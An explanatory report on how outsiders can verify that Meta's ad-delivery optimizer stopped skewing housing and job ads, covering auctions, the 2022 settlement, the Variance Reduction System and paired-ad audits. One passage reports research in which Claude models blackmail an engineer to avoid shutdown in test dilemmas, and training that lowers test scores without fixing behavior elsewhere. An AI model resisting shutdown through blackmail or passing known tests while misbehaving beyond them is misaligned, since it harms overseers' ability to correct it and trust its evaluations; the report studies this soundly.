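# Verifying from outside that a deployed optimizer has stopped a harmful behavior

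## How ad delivery becomes biased and what Meta agreed to change

Ad delivery is the automated process by which an online platform chooses who sees an ad from among the people the advertiser has made eligible. Meta (Facebook, Inc. until 2021) uses an optimizer to do this on Facebook and Instagram. Each time there is space for an ad on a user's screen, the optimizer scores the competing ads and shows the one with the highest score. Researchers have found that this process can show ads for homes and jobs to skewed audiences, such as mostly male or mostly white ones, even when the advertiser didn't request it. In this report, "skew" means a difference between demographic groups that comes from the delivery system rather than the advertiser's choices.

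In 2022 Meta settled a US government lawsuit over skew in housing ads and promised to change its delivery system. When any owner of an optimizing system announces a repair, people without access to the system need a way to tell whether the harmful behavior has stopped. Meta's case is unusually useful for studying this problem because outsiders ran experiments on the system before and after the change, and the settlement set a numerical target for Meta to meet.

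### How an ad reaches a user

An ad passes through two stages. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) calls the first ad creation. In this stage, the advertiser supplies a headline, text and image, chooses an audience, and sets a budget and a goal. Choosing the audience is called targeting. For example, an advertiser can target a region and an age range, or upload a list of its own customers. The people who match make up the ad's eligible audience.

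The advertiser's goal also affects who sees the ad. An advertiser can ask for as many showings as possible, clicks, or app installations. According to Meta's *Bidding overview* (updated June 2026), the platform uses this goal to decide who gets the ad, so an ad aimed at app installations goes to people who are more likely to install the app.

Delivery is the second stage. Each time a user scrolls towards a place where an ad can appear, the platform gathers the ads whose targeting includes that user and holds an auction among them. In the account that the company gives in Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the ad with the highest total value wins:

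total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The advertiser bid is the amount the advertiser will pay for each action it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely this person is to take that action, based on their behavior on and off Facebook, the ad's content, the time of day and other signals. Other models produce the quality score from evidence such as how often people hide the ad and whether its language is sensational. A pacing multiplier then speeds up or slows the ad's spending so that the budget lasts as long as the advertiser wanted.

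Advertisers generally set a budget and let the platform bid for them, user by user. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta's machine learning controls all three values in the formula and that advertisers don't learn any of them.

An impression is one showing of an ad, while reach is the number of different people who see the ad at least once. Imana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The woman accounts for half of the impressions but is only one of the 101 people reached. The 2022 settlement uses impressions, whereas Ali and colleagues used reach in their experiments, so percentages from the two can't be compared directly.

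### How the auction produces skew

An example with invented numbers shows how skew can arise. A landlord advertises an apartment to an eligible audience that contains two groups, A and B, and sets clicks as the goal. Over a day, there are 1,000 chances to show the ad to people in each group. The model has detected that people in group A click on ads like this one slightly more often.

| | Group A | Group B |
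|---|---|---|
| Advertiser bid per click | 200 cents | 200 cents |
| Estimated action rate | 3% | 2% |
| Bid × rate | 6 cents | 4 cents |
| Ad quality score | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Total value | 7 cents | 5 cents |
| Auctions won out of 1,000 | 625 | 375 |

For the last row, we assume that the total value of the strongest rival ad is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 10 cents for both groups. The landlord's ad then wins (7 − 2)/8 of its auctions for group A, or 62.5%, and (5 − 2)/8 for group B, or 37.5%. The landlord chose an audience split evenly between the groups, but the ad reached five people in group A for every three in group B.

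That ratio is larger than the three-to-two ratio of the click rates because an auction has only one winner, and a modest lead in score can decide it. If the strongest rival's score were always 6 cents, group A would see the ad every time and group B would never see it. The landlord gains very little from the skew, getting about 26 clicks from the 1,000 impressions instead of the 25 that an even split would have brought. Real models score individuals rather than groups, and the scores of any two groups overlap, but a gap between the averages is enough to skew who sees the ad.

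Skew can arise even when the predictions are equal. Suppose both groups have a click rate of 2.5%, so the ad's total value is 6 cents for everyone, but other advertisers compete harder for group B, with the strongest rival between 4 and 12 cents. The landlord's ad now wins half of its auctions for group A and a quarter for group B, and two thirds of its impressions go to group A. Ali and colleagues found a similar effect on Facebook. When they ran one ad with different budgets, the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. This fits a hypothesis from earlier work by Lambrecht and Tucker that women may cost more to reach, so a cheap ad loses the auctions for them. Their ad for science and technology education had reached more men than women, although women clicked on it more often.

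### Why removing an input may not remove the skew

This kind of bias emerges from the interaction of parts, none of which contains an instruction to produce it. The landlord chose an even audience, the model estimated clicks, the rivals bid for customers, and the auction picked the highest number. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, who built Meta's remedy, refer to a possible "unintentional unfairness" in ad ranking in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Checking each part separately would not rule out such a bias. Ali and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that classifiers can each be fair alone and still produce an unfair result together, and Meta says that ad systems of this type consist of hundreds of interacting models.

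For housing, employment and credit ads in the US and Canada, Meta agreed to find and remove model inputs that draw on characteristics such as age or gender in a user's profile, along with inputs whose names suggest such characteristics. But some of the click model's many other inputs correlate with group membership. If people in groups A and B differ in the pages they visit and the ads they have clicked on before, the model can still arrive at roughly 3% and 2% without the group label. The white paper acknowledges that differences in who sees an ad can arise in a system that doesn't explicitly depend on demographic characteristics. Removing inputs from the click model also doesn't affect the second mechanism, in which other advertisers' bids cause the skew.

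Meta had already tried the deletion approach with another tool, Special Ad Audiences, which let advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers. The tool measured resemblance without using age, gender or ZIP code, but Imana and colleagues report that an outside audit by Sapiezynski and others still found demographic bias in it.

Whether a better model would reduce the bias depends on why the click rates differ. A model trained on too little data about group B may underestimate that group's interest, and better training could correct the mistake. But the estimate may also be accurate. Meta's white paper acknowledges that people's preferences in an area like housing can reflect historical injustice. If they do, a model that predicts those preferences well will carry the injustice into ad delivery, and improving the model will not help.

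Meta's eventual remedy, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), therefore acts on the outcome. It compares the people who have seen an ad with the ad's eligible audience and adjusts the ad's bids to bring the two closer, whatever the cause of the gap. In the landlord's case, multiplying the bid for group B by 1.5 would raise its total value from 5 to 7 cents, level with group A, while the click estimates would stay at 3% and 2%. (The real system has no data on which group a given user belongs to and has to use other signals.) A remedy like this reduces the skew without removing its cause, so it has to keep running for as long as the underlying differences last.

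### From targeting to delivery, 2016 to 2026

The first public findings concerned targeting. In October 2016, reporters at the investigative newsroom ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories and excluded users whom Facebook had labeled as having an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people, based on the pages and posts they had liked. Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing ads that indicate a preference by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. According to a joint statement by Facebook and its opponents, released through the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2019), civil rights groups, a union, workers and consumers brought five lawsuits and charges against Facebook between 2016 and 2018.

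Facebook settled those cases in March 2019. According to the ACLU's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices*, the company agreed to move housing, job and credit ads to a separate portal, where advertisers could not target by age, gender, ZIP code or any area with a radius of less than 15 miles. The agreement included three years of monitoring, according to the ACLU's *Facebook Settles Civil Rights Cases by Making Sweeping Changes*. These rules restrict advertisers, so they would have changed nothing for the landlord, whose targeting was already even.

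Later that month, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act. HUD (2019) alleged that the company restricted who could see housing ads, and ProPublica reported that the complaint extended to bias in the delivery algorithm. Facebook responded that HUD had "no evidence" of such bias. Within weeks, Ali and colleagues published evidence from their own ads, on which they had spent over $8,500. They ran different ads at the same time, targeting the same audience, so that the advertiser's choices could not explain a difference in who saw them. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female. Housing ads with identical targeting and budgets reached audiences that ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black. The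 researchers noted that their results described their own ads and could not show how housing or job ads are delivered in general.

HUD's case passed to the Justice Department, which sued Meta on June 21, 2022. It was the first federal suit to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, and it covered the delivery system as well as the targeting tools. The government alleged a more direct cause than the one described above, that Meta fed data about users' race and sex into the algorithms that predict which ads are relevant to whom. The two sides filed their settlement on the same day as the complaint, so no trial established how much of the skew came from that data.

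The court entered the settlement on June 27, 2022. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* case page. It also stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and agreed to build VRS. Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights, said in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) that the company also planned to use VRS voluntarily for employment and credit ads.

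Meta launched VRS for US housing ads on January 9, 2023. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it and Meta had agreed on numerical targets and that a consulting firm, Guidehouse, would verify whether Meta met them. Meta had extended VRS to US employment and credit ads by October 26, 2023, according to an update to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), but the settlement's targets bind Meta only for housing. The agreement provided for court oversight and regular review through June 27, 2026, a term that has now expired.

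HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination in 2019, days after the company had agreed to change its targeting rules. In *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination*, the Associated Press (2019) quoted a department official as saying that HUD still had a responsibility until it could "verify that there is an end of the discriminatory practices". That standard is hard to meet for ad delivery. Advertisers can see how many impressions an ad made and how many people it reached by age, gender and region, but not by race. Only Meta can see the estimated action rates, the rival bids and the adjustments that VRS makes. To confirm that the bias is gone, an outside observer would have to find out which groups saw the ads after the change and work out which groups would have seen them if delivery had been free of skew. The observer would also need enough impressions to tell a small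 remaining skew from none, and would have to repeat the exercise later, because Meta keeps retraining and adjusting the system and its behavior may change.

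## What it means to say the behavior has stopped

When a company says it has fixed a biased ad system, it can mean several things. Engineers may have removed part of the system, such as a data field or a targeting option. A measurement of the system's output may have fallen below some limit. The process that made the optimizer produce the skew may have stopped, or the people who were missing out may now be better off. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and each needs its own evidence.

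| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A named data field or feature no longer feeds the system | Source code, model documentation, or an inspection by someone with access |
| Output | A stated measure of skew is below a stated limit | Measurements of real or test ads, with the method and limit fixed beforehand |
| Cause | The process that produced the skew no longer does so | Tests in unfamiliar conditions, and tests with any corrective system switched off |
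| Benefit | The people harmed now get more of what they were missing | Counts of people reached in each group, and ideally of viewings, applications and leases |

### Removing an input: Special Ad Audiences

Facebook's settlement of March 2019 provided an unusually clean test of the input claim. For housing, job and credit ads, Special Ad Audiences replaced an older tool called Lookalike Audiences. With either tool, an advertiser uploads a list of people, called the source audience, and the tool finds similar users in a country the advertiser chooses. The advertiser also sets the size of the new audience, from 1% to 10% of that country's population. The settlement barred Special Ad Audiences from considering a user's age, gender, ZIP code, relationship status, religious views, school, political views or "interested in" field. The tool could still use country, region, profession and field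 of study.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the change made the resulting audiences less biased. They fed both tools the same deliberately lopsided lists. For gender, they drew lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records and varied the share of men from none to all. They turned each list into one Lookalike audience and one Special Ad audience, showed both the same ad for Google's search engine, and read the results from the statistics that Facebook gives advertisers. (They could use one ad throughout because Facebook didn't check whether an ad declared as a housing, job or credit ad really was one.)

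This method combines the effects of the tool and the delivery system. For instance, when the source list had equal numbers of men and women, ads for the Lookalike audience went to about 70% men, perhaps because of competition from other advertisers. But delivery affected both audiences, so comparing the two tools still shows the effect of the missing fields.

Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race, and Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach in a day. In their example, a Lookalike audience built from 10,000 white voters had an estimated reach of 397,000. When they excluded a separate list of 900,000 white voters, the estimate fell to 360,000. The audience therefore included about 37,000 people from the excluded list, or 46% of the 81,000 people on that list whom an ad could reach. They repeated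 the subtraction with a list of Black voters to see whether the audience included a larger share of one group than the other.

| Source audience | What the researchers measured | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among those shown the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among those shown the ad | over 99% | over 95% |
| All Black | Share of the large Black list included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
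| All Black | Share of the large white list included | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| All white | Share of the large Black list included | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| All white | Share of the large white list included | 42.0% | 35.8% |

Removing gender from the inputs barely changed the gender results. For age, lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of 21.9 under both tools. For race, the gap in the table is wider for Special Ad Audiences, at 50 percentage points against 45 when the source audience was Black, but the new tool was slightly less biased in a repeat with 20 separate lists for each race. The racial results are weaker because most members of these audiences were not on the voter lists, so their race was unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues called these results suggestive but not conclusive.

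The researchers also tested the tool as an employer might use it, with Facebook as the employer. They generated over 12 million possible email addresses ending in @fb.com, which Facebook matched to 11,000 users, and asked for a Special Ad audience of similar people. When they ran a job ad to that audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first group and 15% of the second.

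The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement and wrote that they believed it had implemented the tool correctly. If so, the input claim was true even though the output had hardly changed. But their experiment could not have verified the input claim. If other inputs carry nearly the same information as gender, the audience will look much the same whether or not the gender field is still there. The drop from 96.1% to 91.2% is consistent with removing a field, but also with other changes, so an outsider would need access to the model to determine which inputs it uses.

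The difference between inputs and outputs also mattered in law. In August 2019 HUD proposed a rule on claims that a practice harms a protected group, whatever its intent. A defendant could have answered such a claim by showing that its model used no close substitutes for protected characteristics and predicted something legitimate. Sapiezynski and colleagues objected that the same approach had produced Special Ad Audiences. Checking inputs one at a time also misses weak proxies that combine into a strong one, a problem they cite from earlier research.

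Sometimes the input claim is in dispute. In the 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop letting employers exclude older workers from job ads. According to lawyers at Gupta Wessler, who represent the group Real Women in Trucking, the group's later legal complaint alleges that Meta still allowed employers to do this. An ordinary advertiser can check this kind of claim by opening the ad portal and looking for the option, so it is much easier to verify than a claim about what goes into a model.

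### Meeting a limit while the cause remains

VRS, the system that Meta built under the 2022 settlement, was designed to make the output claim true. Imana and colleagues ran the same ad with and without VRS in 18 comparisons by race. They estimated that the gap between the ad's actual and eligible audiences was always above 10% without VRS and always below 10% with it. The ads run without VRS show that the rest of the delivery system would still have produced the skew. This may not matter to someone looking for a home as long as VRS keeps correcting the skew, but it matters a lot to anyone deciding whether monitoring can end.

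The way a limit is met can also make the measurement less informative. The training of language models provides an example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them on fictional dilemmas in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to reduce this behavior, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. The rate of misbehavior, averaged over three such tests, began at 22%.

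Training on cases like those in the tests lowered the rate of misbehavior on the tests. About 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined the unethical option brought the rate down only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values brought it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of situations, even though the test results alone suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

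The researchers then trained the model on a different kind of example, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This training produced the same improvement on the original tests with 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) instead of about 85 million, and the model also did better on the broader audit. Two versions of the model therefore had about the same test score but behaved differently elsewhere. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

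Kutasov and colleagues regard training on test-like cases as risky because it can "narrowly fix the symptom" and leave developers less able to detect what remains. Their own broader audit also covers a finite set of failures, and they say that a 0% score on their current tests doesn't guarantee safety in all situations. Still, the comparison suggests that an outside auditor should hold back some tests that the operator has never seen. If a platform knew which few ads a regulator would run, it could deliver those ads evenly without changing much else. Nothing in the audits of Meta suggests that it did this, but a good result on a known set of ads could not rule it out.

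### Removing the cause without helping the people harmed

Nobody outside Meta has been able to show that the cause of skew inside its optimizer is gone, so an invented example is needed to show the difference between removing the cause and delivering the benefit. In the earlier example, a landlord's ad won 625 of 1,000 auctions for group A and 375 for group B because the model predicted more clicks from A. Suppose the platform stops predicting individual clicks for housing ads and uses the same conservative estimate of 1.7% for every user. With a bid of 200 cents and a quality score of 1 cent, the ad's total value is now 4.4 cents for everyone. If the strongest rival ad's total value is still equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 10 cents, the landlord's ad wins (4.4 − 2)/8, or 30%, of its auctions for both groups.

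The source of the skew is gone and delivery is perfectly even, but group B now sees the ad 300 times instead of 375. The gap closed because group A lost much more. Fairness researchers call this leveling down. Whether it counts as an improvement depends on whether the harm was unequal treatment, which has ended, or people missing out on homes, which is now worse for group B.

Something like this happened with VRS, although VRS leaves the cause in place. Imana and colleagues found that turning it on lowered the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average for the same budget. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. Even a rise in the number of people reached would be only a partial sign of benefit, because many people who see a housing ad never sign a lease. Landlords hold most of the evidence on what happens after someone clicks on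 an ad.

The benefit claim doesn't depend on the cause claim either. For years, a corrective system could raise the number of Black users who see housing ads while the underlying click model stayed the same. So the four claims aren't stages of progress, with each including the ones before it.

### Where a fix applies

A true claim that the behavior has stopped may cover only one country, one kind of ad or one characteristic. The 2022 settlement dealt with housing ads shown to users in the United States. The campaign group Global Witness tested job ads in other countries.

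The case began in the United Kingdom in 2021, when Global Witness ran job ads on Facebook. According to Arab News, 96% of the people who saw its ad for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw its ad for nursery nurses were women. Global Witness complained to two British regulators. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most.

In the next round, in 2022 and 2023, the group placed ads for real jobs in the UK, France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India and South Africa. The jobs came from the recruitment site Indeed, and the ads' pictures and wording were gender-neutral, a lawyer for the complainants told Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). For the French and Dutch ads, the group specified only that viewers be adults who lived in the country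 or had recently been there, according to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). It set the campaign goal as clicks through to a website, and Facebook's algorithm determined which of the eligible viewers saw the ads.

Across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of those who saw the ad for a mechanic, and women 78.6% of those who saw the ad for a preschool teacher, according to Ekklesia. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of those who saw an ad for a receptionist, and men 79% of those who saw an ad for a chef. Men and women may use Facebook in different numbers or at different hours, which could explain any one of these percentages, but the contrast between ads with the same targeting is much harder to explain that way. The tests do not show whether the algorithm used gender directly or inferred it from other behavior.

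Meta responded that it had "applied targeting restrictions to advertisers" for job, housing and credit ads and did not let them target by gender. But the complaint was about who was shown the ads, and Global Witness had obtained its results without targeting by gender. Carlotta Dotto reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025) that the restrictions were already in force in France and the Netherlands. Meta had changed its delivery algorithm in the US but had not brought that change to Europe.

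Together with women's rights organizations, Global Witness took its results to the equality bodies of both countries. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. This matters for verification because the burden of proof then fell on Meta. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds. Meta had acknowledged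 that gender can be one of the algorithm's data points.

The decision isn't legally binding, though Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Meta declined to comment to CNN. Anadolu Ajansı reports that Meta argued throughout the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Global Witness had also found that some ads went more to certain age groups, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

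France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion about gender on October 10, 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to explain how it would do so. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said in the LexisNexis version of the story. Anadolu Ajansı's article on the two cases, published a year later, mentions no change to the algorithm in either country.

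A fix can also be narrow in scope within a country. In the US, Imana and colleagues found that VRS had a weaker effect on ads declared as job or credit ads. The government's lawsuit included allegations about disability, but VRS measures only gender and estimated race. Someone who reads that Meta "fixed" discrimination in ad delivery would need to ask about each of these limits separately.

### From a met target to an ended harm

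Suppose a reviewer confirms that a platform has met the target in its settlement. It's tempting to conclude that the harm has stopped. The conclusion follows only with the help of several further premises:

1. The reported figures are accurate. A reviewer who recalculates results from the platform's own data can catch errors of arithmetic, but needs independent test ads or deeper access to catch errors in the data.
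2. The metric tracks the behavior that caused the harm. The 2022 settlement counts impressions, for example, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same few people can satisfy it. Comparing the metric with the number of people reached would reveal whether this is happening.
3. The metric covers the ads and people that matter. If a target allows some ads to miss the limit, someone has to check whether those are the ads with the largest audiences.
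4. Any skew below the limit is too small to matter. Experiments can inform this judgment but can't make it. It needs an argument about how many missed opportunities are tolerable.
5. The system behaves in the same way outside the measured cases. Kutasov and colleagues' results show how this can fail, and only tests that the operator did not prepare for can support it.
6. A smaller skew leaves the people harmed better off. Leveling down is the obvious exception, and ruling it out takes counts of people in each group before and after the change.

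A compliance report shows that the target was met, but all six of these premises need other support. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%. If any premise is false, the harm may still have ended, but meeting the target is no longer a good reason to believe it has.

### A definition that outsiders can test

An outside test needs a narrower definition of "stopped" than the everyday one. A behavior can be defined as stopped if the evidence shows, at a stated level of confidence, that its size was below a margin chosen in advance for a stated population and period.

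The description of the behavior has to include a rule for combining results from different ads. The audience for Global Witness's mechanic ad was 90.9% men, and the audience for its preschool teacher ad was 21.4% men. If the two audiences were the same size, the average would be about 56% men, which looks nearly balanced even though both ads were heavily skewed. Measuring the size of each gap regardless of its direction, or counting the ads that exceed a limit, avoids this problem. The population is the set of ads, users, countries and characteristics that the claim covers.

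The margin is the largest remaining skew that would still count as stopped. It has to be above zero, because no finite number of ads could show that the skew is exactly zero. Auditors have to set the margin before they see the results, or they could choose one that the results happen to meet. The confidence level limits how often a system may pass wrongly. At 95%, a system whose true skew is at or above the margin should pass no more than 5% of the time. This standard is stricter than finding no statistically significant skew, which can easily happen just because the test is very small.

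The period matters because platforms keep changing their systems, so a result for January to June may not hold in July. A complete claim might be that, with 95% confidence, from January to June at least 95% of US housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions reached an audience whose Black share was within 5 percentage points of the Black share of the eligible audience. Someone who disagrees can say which part they think is wrong and test it.

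This definition covers only whether the harmful output has stopped. A company would also have to show that the result holds with the corrective system switched off before claiming that the cause is gone. If it claimed that people are better off, it would have to show at least that more people in the harmed group were being reached.

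## Tracing skew to the optimizer with paired ads

Suppose an ad with neutral targeting reaches an audience that is 60% men. The optimizer may have scored the ad higher for men because of what the ad is about. But perhaps more men were online that day, or other advertisers were paying more to reach women, in which case an ad on any subject would have reached mostly men. Nobody can check whether a change to the optimizer worked without separating these causes.

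### What a single ad leaves open

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) had this problem with the ad mentioned earlier, which offered "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and math). They ran it on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted all adults. Men received about 2.5 million impressions and women about 2.0 million, although women who saw the ad clicked on it slightly more often (0.167%, compared with 0.131% for men). The gap in impressions was widest between ages 35 and 44, where men received 45% more.

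The researchers then tried to rule out explanations one at a time. Women made up 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide, and in the US the platform offered advertisers 33 million women with an interest in science or engineering and 26 million men, so a shortage of women didn't explain the gap. Neither did World Bank measures of women's education and employment in each country. Price seemed a more likely explanation. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. The STEM campaign had the same maximum bid for both sexes, initially 20 cents, so it would have lost more of the auctions for women.

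Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they could not observe the algorithm. The argument from click rates is also incomplete, because the clicks of women who saw the ad don't reveal what the optimizer had predicted for the women who never saw it. The ad had to win an auction to reach each woman, and the auction favors people with a high predicted click rate. Price and prediction may both have contributed to the skew, and their effects can't be separated with one ad. When the researchers repeated the test on Instagram, men received 86% of the impressions but also clicked more often, so either explanation would fit.

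An advertiser who only wants a balanced audience may not need to know what caused an imbalance. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency whose Google Search ads for small-business support had gone disproportionately to users whom Google labeled male. The agency could correct this by dividing its budget between groups, whatever the cause. A regulator who wants to hold a platform responsible for how it ranks ads has a harder task, because the regulator must establish the cause.

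### How a pair separates the causes

Ali and colleagues' solution was to run different ads side by side and compare their audiences. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, call this the only known approach that isolates the role of the delivery algorithm. In its usual form, it works like this:

1. The auditor builds one audience, often by uploading names from public voter records, and makes it eligible for both ads.
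2. The auditor writes two ads that a biased optimizer would probably send to different groups, such as ads for a job held mostly by men and a job held mostly by women.
3. Both ads get the same budget, bidding settings and objective. The auditor waits until the platform has approved both and then starts them together.
4. From the platform's reports, the auditor calculates a group's share of each ad's audience. (For race, auditors use location as a stand-in.)
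5. The auditor subtracts one share from the other and applies a significance test to see whether chance could easily explain the difference.
6. The auditor repeats the experiment on new audiences, because the platform may have learned from the first run who is likely to respond.

An invented example shows why the comparison helps. Rival advertisers compete harder for group B than for group A. The strongest rival's total value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 10 cents for group A, and between 4 and 12 cents for group B. Ads X and Y each have 1,000 chances to appear in each group. If the optimizer ignores the ads' content, both ads have a total value of 6 cents for everyone. If it uses their content, ad X has a total value of 7 cents for group A and 5 cents for group B, and ad Y has a total value of 5 cents for group A and 7 cents for group B.

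| | Wins in group A | Wins in group B | Group A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ignored, ad X | 500 | 250 | 67% |
| Content ignored, ad Y | 500 | 250 | 67% |
| Content used, ad X | 625 | 125 | 83% |
| Content used, ad Y | 375 | 375 | 50% |

When the optimizer ignores content, each ad looks heavily skewed on its own, but the difference between them is zero. When it uses content, the difference is 33 percentage points, even though ad Y's delivery looks perfectly fair on its own.

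Researchers say that a pair controls for competition, and it does in that rivals' bids can't create a difference between two ads that the optimizer treats alike. But those bids can change the size of a difference that content creates. If rivals competed equally for both groups, with values between 2 and 10 cents, the same scores would give ads X and Y audiences that were 62.5% and 37.5% group A. The gap would be 25 points instead of 33, with no change to the optimizer. So if a gap shrinks after a repair, a change in competition may be part of the reason.

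| Possible influence on the audience | What pairing does about it |
|---|---|
| Who is online, and at what time | Cancels it, if the ads run together |
| Other advertisers' demand for each group | Cancels it as a source of difference, if audience, timing, budget and bidding match |
| How many people on the uploaded list have accounts | Cancels it, because both ads use the same list |
| Qualifications for the advertised jobs | Cancels it only if both jobs have the same requirements |
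| Users' interest in the product or familiarity with the brand | Leaves it in |
| The image, wording and linked website | Leaves them in, unless the auditor keeps them the same |
| A bias that affects both ads equally | Hides it |

The last row describes a serious limitation for anyone checking a repair. If an optimizer undervalued women by the same amount for every job ad, both ads in a pair would reach too few women and the difference between them would be zero. Paired ads can also miss price effects. Ali and colleagues found one by varying the budget of a single ad, and a pair with equal budgets would have missed it. A zero difference means that the optimizer isn't sorting people by what distinguishes the two ads, but both audiences may still be skewed.

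### Images that only a machine could read

Ali and colleagues began with ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics and built them up one element at a time. When the ads had a blank image and no text, they differed only in the website they linked to, and the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad. Adding a headline and text made little difference, but once the ads had pictures, the bodybuilding ad reached over 75% men and the cosmetics ad over 90% women.

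The skew was there from the start, so Facebook had not shown each ad to a mixed audience first and then followed the clicks. When the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates didn't change significantly, so users' reactions were unlikely to have caused the reversal.

To test this more directly, the researchers took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women and made copies that were 98% transparent. The copies looked like white squares on a user's screen, which the researchers confirmed by showing the ads to themselves. The files still contained the picture data, so software could tell the copies apart. The researchers ran the visible pictures, the transparent copies and five truly blank images at the same time, with identical text and links.

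The transparent "male" pictures reached audiences with a larger share of men than the transparent "female" ones did, and each set had about the same audience as its visible originals. When the researchers targeted audiences built from random phone numbers, about 43% and 39% of the people reached were men. When they targeted all US adults, which gave the optimizer more people to choose from, the shares were about 58% and 44%. People could not have responded differently to pictures they couldn't see, so the difference must have come from automated processing of the image. The experiment can't show what the software recognized in the pictures or how it had learned to associate them with men or women.

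In the same study, the researchers then ran realistic ads for 11 jobs, with five versions for each job. Four versions showed a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and the fifth showed no people. All 55 ads, including the lumber and supermarket ads described earlier, ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy. The janitor ads reached an audience that was over 65% women and over 75% Black. The researchers compared every pair of jobs, and most of the differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

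For housing, they varied whether the home was for rent or for sale and whether it sounded cheap or luxurious. They ran each ad twice and switched which areas supplied the Black and white users, so that a local taste for, say, luxury rentals would not look like a racial difference. They also ran a generic ad that linked to Google. This last ad changes how the results look. The housing ads with the highest share of Black users had about the same audience as the generic ad. The ads that departed most from it were the ones for cheap houses, whose audience was close to half Black and half white. An auditor who treated an even split as normal would have singled out the wrong ads. (The generic ad isn't a perfect zero point either, since even a bare link affected delivery in the bodybuilding test.)

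### Pairing jobs with equal qualifications

A platform could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men than women in the audience were qualified for the work. This defense could matter in court because US employment law allows some selection by qualification. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed pairs of ads to rule it out. The two jobs in each pair had similar requirements, but were at employers or in industries whose existing workforces differed in gender makeup.

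| Job | Ad expected to reach more men | Ad expected to reach more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees are women) | Netflix (35% of technical employees are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of these jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of these jobs in jewelry stores) |

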